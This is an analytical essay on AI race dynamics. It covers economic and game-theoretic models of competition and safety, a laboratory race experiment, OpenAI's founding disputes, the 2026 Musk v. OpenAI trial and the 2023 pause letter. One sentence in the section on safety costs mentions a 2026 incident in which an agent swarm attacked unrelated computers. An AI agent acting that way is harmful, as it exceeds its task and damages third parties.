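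In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a similar race, in which three companies decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. They start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and are trying to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains from getting there early, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. In the model, the companies take 18 months if they race, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a rule made all three devote the same share of computing power to capabilities, set at the level that maximises their joint returns, they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

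These are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and chose the intensity of the competition so that the model would reproduce the racing case. The calculation therefore assumes a race and cannot show that one exists. It also assumes that safety researchers keep learning as time passes, and without that assumption neither the racing companies nor the common rule would slow down. What it can show is how such a race responds to changes:

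- With two companies instead of three, the race takes about 28 months and the risk falls to 53 per cent. With four, it takes under 15 months and the risk is 81 per cent.
- If one company alone adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than from a common rule.
- If all three must spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety instead of 5, they also race harder. The risk falls to 54 per cent, whereas a common rule on speed with the same safety spending would bring it down to 4.
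- If every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule.

The result on publication is the opposite of the usual worry that openness speeds everyone up, but it holds only if companies publish everything immediately. Gan acknowledges that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings. The result on safety spending is more useful for policy. It suggests that a law requiring only more safety work would help somewhat, but that companies would offset part of the benefit by developing AI faster.

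Competition can also make companies too cautious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies release AI too early when being first pays well, but may also hold back too long while they wait to learn from a rival's experience. A government that assumed competition always makes companies reckless would sometimes delay releases that were already overdue.

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) worked out when regulating a race helps and when it does harm. Developers in their model compete over many rounds for a large final prize. A developer that ignores safety works faster, at *s* times the speed of a careful one, but runs a risk *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better.

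When the prize is close and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work (*s* = 1.5), a group in which everyone cuts corners collects its winnings 1.5 times as fast but keeps them with probability 1 − *p*. The group would do better with everyone safe once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, or 0.33. But an individual developer also gains by beating safe rivals. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, while a safe developer takes half against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. The unsafe developer's share is three times as large on average, so safe behaviour spreads only when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78.

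Regulation therefore helps when the risk of a setback is between 0.33 and 0.78, because developers in that range choose speed even though all of them would gain from safety. Above 0.78, fear of a setback keeps developers careful without regulation. Below 0.33, by this calculation, a safety rule leaves them worse off. If the prize is very far off, the problem can reverse, and regulators may need to encourage risk-taking. More competitors widen the range in which regulation helps.

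The limit of 0.33 should not reassure anyone about catastrophic AI. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average winnings, and a setback costs the developers those winnings. They got the same result for a close prize when the racers shared the damage, but this still leaves out harm to people outside the race. A one-in-three chance of losing a civilisation is plainly not worth taking, even if the same chance of losing a product may be. Their work still supports the narrower conclusion that a regulator has to know how large the risk is and how close the prize is before it can tell whether a rule will help. Musk had neither figure in 2017, which is another reason to prefer his insight stage to immediate rules.

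### When rivals can watch each other

Companies in a real race can observe one another and change course, which may let them escape the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate whatever the companies do. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what that knowledge can handle. If it goes further, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits.

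Whether the companies race depends on how the risk compares with the profit from developing faster. When the risk is low, they race. When it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety knowledge, and endless racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did. In between, either outcome can last. Both companies would earn more by keeping to the safe pace, but neither can achieve this alone. In one numerical example, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of under 2 per cent is enough to keep the race going.

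In the model, a disaster costs the companies only their future profits, so a risk that counts as low could be much too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that also cared about losses to others would find it easier to hold back.

Information about rivals helps in this model, contrary to the finding of Armstrong and colleagues. If companies see a rival's new AI model only when it is released, the rival can build up a lead in secret, and a longer delay increases the gain from cheating. If they can see unreleased AI models, they can respond sooner, which reduces that gain. In the 2013 model, each team chooses once and nobody can respond, so the leader learns only how close the laggard is. The later model is the better guide on this point because AI companies release models every few months and watch each other closely. The effect of visibility on cheating also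 explains why enforcement proposals depend so heavily on verification.

Whether companies stop racing depends on trust as well as on how well they can monitor each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company suspects the other will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to the end. Better monitoring can even do harm for a while in this model, because a company that would quickly learn that its rival had stopped is tempted to let the rival stop first.

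### States and a moratorium on superintelligence

People who think a halt is impossible usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to stop if the other stops, and races only because it fears the other will not. Reassurance can therefore be enough to stop the race in a trust dilemma, while promises don't help in a prisoner's dilemma unless somebody can enforce them.

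Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the contest between states for superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Two beliefs might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put their own survival first. They argue that the same beliefs make a race extremely dangerous, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to go to war before that happens, and a state in a hurry may lose control of what it builds. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the American research institute RAND, finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model of the race includes accumulating existential risks.

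*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) calculates how bad the danger would have to be for self-interest to favour a moratorium. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing slows a state down, but it can still win. There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. The model also includes how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and the harm from losing control. A harm of 1 means that catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good.

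Consider two evenly matched states when the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty. Their formulas then give the following results:

- If catastrophe costs less than about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race. This is the trust dilemma.
- Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

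If the loser keeps some of the benefit, so that the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also lowers them.

A race is harder to stop when one side is ahead. In the model, with a lead of 0.2 and a cost between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leading state pauses but the trailing state races because it has a chance to catch up. Arguments about what the United States would lose by pausing center on whether China would do the same.

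Anyone who takes extinction seriously will put the loss from it far above 9, and on that view a moratorium looks easy. Roussel and colleagues recognise that this result depends on governments agreeing. They argue that perceived risk is rising, citing the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order and the Bletchley summit. But Trump has since revoked that order, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. They also treat each state as a single rational actor that chooses once, and they set aside the problem of checking compliance. Two of the seven authors, one of them co-founder Anthony Aguirre, hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The algebra still shows that racing is not always in a state's interest, but it does not establish that the United States or China has reached the point where it should stop.

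### What people do in a laboratory race

Researchers can't rerun the AI race to test how competition changes it, so they have tried a small version with volunteers. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

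The results did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and a player's general attitude to risk did little to predict their choices. The researchers then searched the data for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent had done so. This result was robust, but the evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had so far chosen only safe development were less likely to switch to unsafe development if they were ahead, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

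The volunteers may have chosen unsafe development for the money rather than because of the competition. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play the same game, lists the payoffs. Two safe players earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. When the choices differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Unsafe development therefore paid better in every round whatever the opponent did, and the experiment had no comparison group without a competitor. It still gives some support to the idea that one player's carelessness makes the other careless, which fits the trust dilemma better than the prisoner's dilemma.

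### Whether safety costs speed

All these models assume that a careful developer is slower or poorer than a careless one. This is often true, because staff and computing power that go to safety are not available for anything else, and testing takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company which delays a release to run more tests risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. One of the 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects market pressure to make companies release models even when they privately think serious harm is probable.

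But competition does not always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that legal liability and the value of reliable systems can change the outcome. No business wants to buy agents that attack unrelated computers, as the swarm did in the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, so a company that trains its agents to keep to their task is also improving its product. The trade-off between speed and safety is much sharper for work on preventing rare disasters. If a company spends months testing for a failure that may happen once in a million uses, it delays its product without improving anything a customer would notice. This is the kind of safety that the race models describe well and that matters most to people who fear losing control of AI.

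Companies also have a reputation to protect. A comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station, because it would turn the public and regulators against them. This gives each company a reason to be careful, but the reason is weaker if the backlash falls on the whole industry. After Three Mile Island, it hit even nuclear operators who had done nothing wrong. If an AI accident did the same, each company would bear only part of the damage from its own carelessness, which is the central problem in Gan's model. Companies would then have more reason to support common standards than to exceed them alone.

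### The "race to the top"

Amodei responds to the race argument that competition can also raise standards. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and others copy it because they want the same staff, customers and press coverage. He says the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, for example, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

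This is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce and some of them care about safety. In the terms of the 2013 model, a precaution that attracts talent lowers a team's score but also adds to its capability. But the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company, and he names no practice that spread this way. The mechanism also works only for practices that outsiders can see and value. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, found in CNAS (2026) that pressure from users could favor more safety or less, depending on how AI companies choose to make money.

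Amodei admits that a company has more influence on others if it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Yet in the same essay he asks for laws that would require risk assessments and limit the speed of development. He wouldn't need those laws if the race to the top were enough by itself. The race probably raises standards on particular practices, but it is much harder for a company to slow the field by example, because slowing down also gives its rivals an advantage.

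### Describing a race or starting one

Talk of an AI race may help cause one. Han and colleagues wrote in 2019 that how people talk about the race, and about how close its finish is, might strongly affect its course, though they left this out of their model. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier warnings, including one in a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, that race rhetoric can undermine cooperation on responsible development.

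Developers in a prisoner's dilemma race whatever anybody says, but in a trust dilemma each side acts on its guess about the other, so a speech that convinces everyone a race is unavoidable can cause one. Musk's remarks to the governors could have had this effect. He meant them as a case for a regulator, but in e-Discovery Team's transcript he imagines a threatened company concluding, "I guess we need to build it too". An executive who believed him and saw no regulator coming had a reason to speed up. Putin, in his lecture to the students, told rivals more plainly that second place meant subjection.

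Companies would compete for customers and staff whatever they called it, but the way they talk about the rivalry can change whether each expects the others to hold back. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would probably favour stopping if all the others would stop. His answer helps tell the two dilemmas apart, because somebody in a prisoner's dilemma who knew the others would stop would carry on and take the prize. Amodei's reply is less informative, since players in either dilemma prefer a world where everyone stops to one where everyone races. Neither man had to act on his answer, as nobody was about to stop.

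Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei's essay that September, Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in supporting a slower pace, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Such statements can help in a trust dilemma, provided each company can see whether the others act on them.

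## OpenAI as an answer to the race

Musk had helped found OpenAI nineteen months before he told the governors that no AI company could risk holding back. He and the other founders hoped to make the race safer by entering it. They discussed their reasons in emails that later became public, mostly through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

### The case for a counterweight to Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. He added that if AI was coming anyway, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn start-up-style rewards if it worked. The project would also "comply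 with/aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation".

DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, worried Musk most. In February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence that DeepMind held such a philosophy. Two months later he told an aide that he and the others had created OpenAI to spread AI's power widely, so that no single company or person would control it.

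The founders wanted to build general AI first and also to keep anyone from holding too much power, two aims that were hard to reconcile. In June 2015 Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. But whoever built it would have the concentrated power that Musk feared in Google's hands, at least until they gave it away. It therefore mattered a great deal who would govern the nonprofit. Altman first proposed that a panel of himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires decide what counted as the good of the world. By November he was planning bylaws that required the board's consent before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity.

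Altman's starting point was also weaker than it looks, because even if nobody can stop AI for good, governments might still be able to inspect it or slow it down, as Musk urged in 2017. Altman went straight from the claim that AI could not be stopped to the question of who should build it first.

Altman and Musk did plan to ask for rules. In the same June email, Altman mentioned a "regulation letter" and suggested releasing it only once the project was under way, with a message that he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk off the list of signatories, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Lawmakers may listen more to a working laboratory than to a worried outsider. But by Governor Hickenlooper's reasoning, the letter should have come first, because people with a stake in an industry have a reason to resist rules for it.

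### What Musk contributed

Musk's best-known contribution was money, although he and the other donors paid far less than they pledged. The first plan was to announce $100 million. In November 2015 Musk proposed $1 billion instead, so that OpenAI would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. OpenAI announced the $1 billion in December, adding that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

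OpenAI later said that Musk had given the nonprofit under $45 million, and that other donors had together given over $90 million, Fortune (2024) reported. By the 2026 trial, the company put Musk's contribution at $38 million, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). He therefore gave less than a twentieth of the announced sum and less than a third of total donations. His share was larger early on. According to notes that co-founder Greg Brockman took in November 2017, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash contributions.

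Musk also helped recruit. The founders badly wanted Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google, and Musk offered to call anyone who was wavering. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk did not want to economise either, and wrote two months later that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world or it would "get whipped by Deepmind".

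He redrafted the opening of the launch announcement, co-chaired the board with Altman, and says he came up with the name.

### A safety-minded entrant is still an entrant

The obvious objection to the plan is that another lab would intensify the race, and the bidding for researchers began before OpenAI had produced anything. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding a team usually makes disaster more likely. Musk's feelings about DeepMind are a good example of what they call enmity.

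The founders could answer that they worried about more than accidents. A monopolist might build an AI system that works perfectly and use it to dominate everyone else, and a second developer could be worth some extra risk of accidents if it prevented that. This is a serious reply, but it requires the second developer to be better governed than the first. Otherwise there would be two developers rushing to build AI that they might use to dominate everyone else, instead of one.

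OpenAI gave a more specific answer in its charter, a draft of which Altman sent to Musk in April 2018. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Musk said the draft "sounds fine". A company that kept this promise would leave the race when it was most dangerous. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough, and it would have to decide when it had the most to lose by saying yes.

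OpenAI's founders wanted one counterweight to Google, and there are now at least three. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, also in the name of safety, and Musk later founded xAI. Each new company could repeat the 2015 argument that Google shouldn't be trusted to develop advanced AI first, and apply it to OpenAI as well.

The critics were right that OpenAI increased the number of competitors, and they may have been right that it sped up the race, though that is harder to judge. Google rushed out its own chatbot within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But Google's researchers had invented the type of neural network that ChatGPT uses, so somebody would probably have built a similar product before long.

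### Whether to share the results

OpenAI's plan to publish its work drew a separate objection within a week. On 17 December 2015 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published the essay "Should AI Be Open?". He asked readers to suppose that AI jumps quickly from below human ability to far above it, and that a safe system takes longer to build than an unsafe one. If a careful laboratory published its designs and then paused to work on control, a less careful group could use them to finish first. Openness protects against a single owner with too much power, but Alexander thought this was the greater danger only if AI advanced slowly and was easy to control.

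On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court documents sent Musk a link to the essay, warning that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever summarised the argument fairly and largely conceded it. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. The "open" in the name, he said, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

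Within a month of OpenAI's launch, the founders had privately agreed that its openness was temporary. But that March, Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that giving research away might not be the best approach in the longer term. He also defended wide access, arguing that many AI agents of about the same ability "could keep any one bad actor in check". Musk approved the draft.

Brockman's argument assumes that nobody pulls far ahead and that defending is about as easy as attacking. The argument is reasonable for hacking, where defenders with good AI can look for the same flaws as attackers. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a thousand well-meaning owners of an AI system cannot easily undo the harm from a weapon that one malicious owner releases.

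Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who co-wrote the 2013 race model, argued in a 2017 paper, "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", that openness was mostly good in the short term, and that sharing safety techniques and goals was probably good in the long term too. But he thought sharing source code and scientific results could be harmful later, because it would tighten the competition just as advanced AI arrived. A developer can take a precaution that delays it by six months if it has a long lead, but not if its rivals have all its results. Li Gan's 2026 model leads to the opposite conclusion, but only if every company publishes everything at once, which OpenAI could not bring about alone.

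In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Musk had hired from OpenAI to work at Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI might be making things worse if it kept publishing its research but could not seriously compete with Google. Google, he said, could copy any advance immediately and apply it on a far larger scale. Musk called him "exactly right". By then Musk had concluded that OpenAI's openness was helping Google, the company OpenAI was supposed to counterbalance.

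### The struggle for control, 2017 and 2018

OpenAI needed much more money than its founders had expected. In June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that engineers had learned to run a single experiment across hundreds of chips at once. Rich companies could already run more experiments than a small laboratory, and now they could run bigger ones too. The smallest computer cluster that could compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger. In July, Sutskever estimated that somebody could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He meant this as encouragement, but $10 billion was ten times the sum OpenAI had announced and many times what donors had paid.

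That month Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had definitely been the right choice early on but might not be any longer, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Musk forwarded them an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote. He called this perhaps another reason to change course from the nonprofit, which the founders had set up because of a different competitor.

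The negotiations soon turned to who would be in charge. In late August Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, told him that Brockman and Sutskever had one firm condition, a guarantee that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. She thought they might accept near-full control by Musk for two or three years if he put in enough hours. "This is very annoying," Musk replied. "Please encourage them to go start a company."

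As the talks continued, Musk wanted more than half of the shares and, according to OpenAI (2024), the job of chief executive. On 13 September he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Under his proposal, he would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. The board would then grow to 12 or, more likely, 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the votes. Two days later his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose, called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

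On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they wanted to work with Musk, but that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they shared Musk's fear of a dictatorship by Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and so opposed any structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he wanted to. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

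"Unilateral absolute control" overstates what Musk had proposed, since he would have had only four votes out of sixteen. But he had also proposed that new directors would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so his four directors could have blocked every newcomer and kept their majority on a board of seven. Musk may well have meant to give up control quickly, but he would have decided whether it happened. Brockman and Sutskever were making the same argument about Musk that he and Altman had made about Google, and it was at least as strong when applied to Musk.

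Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He told them to either start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. The next morning, Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

Musk then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla. By OpenAI's account, he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion, but the team did not want to work there. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected to buying a chip start-up through Tesla, because Tesla owed its shareholders a return that OpenAI's mission might not provide. They and Altman considered raising money by selling a new cryptocurrency, but the idea worried OpenAI's safety staff and Musk eventually rejected it. On 31 January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The next day he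 wrote that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google, and that even Tesla's chance of becoming a counterweight was small, though not zero.

Musk left the board on 20 February. OpenAI said publicly that his departure would avoid a future conflict with Tesla's AI work, which was true but left out the five months of quarrelling before it. In December he gave OpenAI a 0 per cent chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change, adding, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

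Three months later, OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. It raised $13 billion from Microsoft between 2019 and 2023, so an organization meant to be a counterweight to Google came to depend on another technology giant. Musk was wrong that only Tesla could pay for a rival to Google, but right about the scale of money involved.

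### Two readings of the same notes

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding mission. Both sides relied on the emails above, notes of phone calls and Brockman's private journal. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints passages from Musk's court filing beside longer extracts from the originals.

In his filing, Musk said he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. The phrase comes from notes of a September 2017 call, in which he wanted to work out how to move from a nonprofit to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp", both of which are types of company. OpenAI concludes that he wanted a for-profit, and the notes strongly support this. But he also said in the call that the nonprofit should continue "in some form" and that they must not lose the "moral high ground". He had accepted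 a for-profit company with a charitable purpose under his own leadership, which does not mean he had accepted any for-profit company the others might later build without him.

Brockman's journal is more awkward for OpenAI. On 6 November 2017, while Musk was pressing for a commitment to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they could not say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He added that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. Musk's lawyers presented these lines as a confession. OpenAI reads them as evidence of scruples, since Brockman and Sutskever saw that accepting Musk's terms would be dishonest and so never accepted them.

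OpenAI's reading fits most of the entry, but not the sentence in which Brockman wrote that Musk would be able to say, "correctly", that they had not been honest with him in the end, because they still wanted a for-profit company but without him in it. In September, Zilis had told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue with the nonprofit, so he had reason to think they had dropped the idea. They seem to have been less than candid with him that autumn, but they were open about the for-profit plan by March 2019, when Altman sent Musk the announcement of the for-profit arm before publishing it. Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

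### The 2026 trial

Musk originally brought 26 claims. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), four were due for trial against OpenAI and its executives by early April 2026: unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. Musk dropped the two fraud claims days before the trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April. To win the charitable trust claim, he had to show that his dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a formal trust binding OpenAI to its charitable purpose, and that they had breached it. He accused Microsoft of helping them breach it.

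Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit structure and order up to $150 billion to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI complained in its filing that, on the eve of trial, he had replaced the only remedy he had been pursuing as part of a "coordinated PR campaign".

At trial, safety came up mainly as evidence of what the founders had promised. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" whose mission was the safe, open development of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He said Musk had worried since college about computers becoming smarter than people. Molo argued that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, OpenAI abandoned its commitments to safety and open-source publication and enriched insiders. Brockman testified that his own stake was worth about $30 billion.

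Sutskever's email of January 2016 weakens the complaint about openness, since Musk had agreed that OpenAI need not share its science, but it has no bearing on whether the company later neglected safety. On control, the jury heard from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Altman's testimony that he and the others founded OpenAI partly to keep any single person from controlling AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". The events of 2023 suggest that the nonprofit board was a weaker safeguard against such control than the founders had intended.

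OpenAI's lawyers concentrated on Musk's motives. "We are here because Mr. Musk didn't get his way with OpenAI," William Savitt said in his opening statement. In closing, his colleague Sarah Eddy asked why Musk had set up xAI as a for-profit company if he believed that AGI belonged in an open-source nonprofit, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The question effectively challenged Musk's sincerity, but OpenAI's duties do not depend on his motives, and even a selfish donor can be right that a charity misused his money. Eddy's better argument was that Musk had given his $38 million without conditions, so there was no trust for him to enforce.

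No document settled the matter. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, as saying the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

On 18 May, after less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not have to say whom they believed about the founding. The time limit was three years, so his claims were timely only if he had learned of the alleged wrongs in 2021 or later. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding. Musk's reply to the 2019 announcement shows at least that he knew about the for-profit arm five years before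 he sued. But he dated the betrayal later. He told Altman "This is a bait and switch" in October 2022, after reading that OpenAI was worth $20 billion.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing, as the verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows. They did not decide whether a charitable trust had ever existed, or whether Altman and Brockman had broken it or enriched themselves unjustly. Savitt was therefore wrong to say that the finding confirmed the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk was equally wrong to claim afterwards that nobody who followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

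The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 per cent, and has special rights over its governance. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* says that the foundation has control in form, but that the company is in practice "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". OpenAI calls the foundation the controlling body and valued its stake at about $130 billion in January 2026, roughly a thousand times what all the early donors gave. The foundation could do a great deal of good with that money, but it is much less certain that it could make the company stop competing, as the 2018 charter promises.

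Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit expired was a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). By 26 May, Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the trial on antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*).

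## The six-month pause proposed in March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available to the public, on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. When the press reported the letter on 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Musk. The letter was far more specific than his own requests for a regulator.

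### The terms

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on companies to immediately stop training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

The Future of Life Institute said in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors". It did not ask for a halt to AI research in general or for companies to withdraw products already on sale. The institute believed that the companies would like a pause themselves but might feel competitive pressure to carry on, as in a trust dilemma.

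During the six months, the companies and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were also to help policymakers with measures including a regulator dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

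Musk had never settled who should bear the burden of proof. The letter put it on developers, saying they should build powerful systems only once people could be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter agreed and said that point was "now."

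### What the terms left open

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objected that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute replied in its FAQs that training compute was a good proxy, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It gave no number, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it had used for GPT-4, so other companies couldn't have known exactly where the limit was.

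Even a precise threshold would not have covered some of the progress that followed. From 2024, companies made large gains by training existing models to reason at length before answering and by connecting them to other software. A company could have done much of this without training a model bigger than GPT-4.

The letter also did not say how anyone would verify the pause. No American law in March 2023 required companies to report training runs to the government, so at first the public would have had to rely on the companies' own statements.

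How the pause would end was the least clear part of the proposal. Nobody had a test that could show an advanced AI system to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and six months was a very short time to invent one. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The pause would therefore either end before the work was done or last much longer than the headlines suggested, and the letter's wording, "at least 6 months", allowed both.

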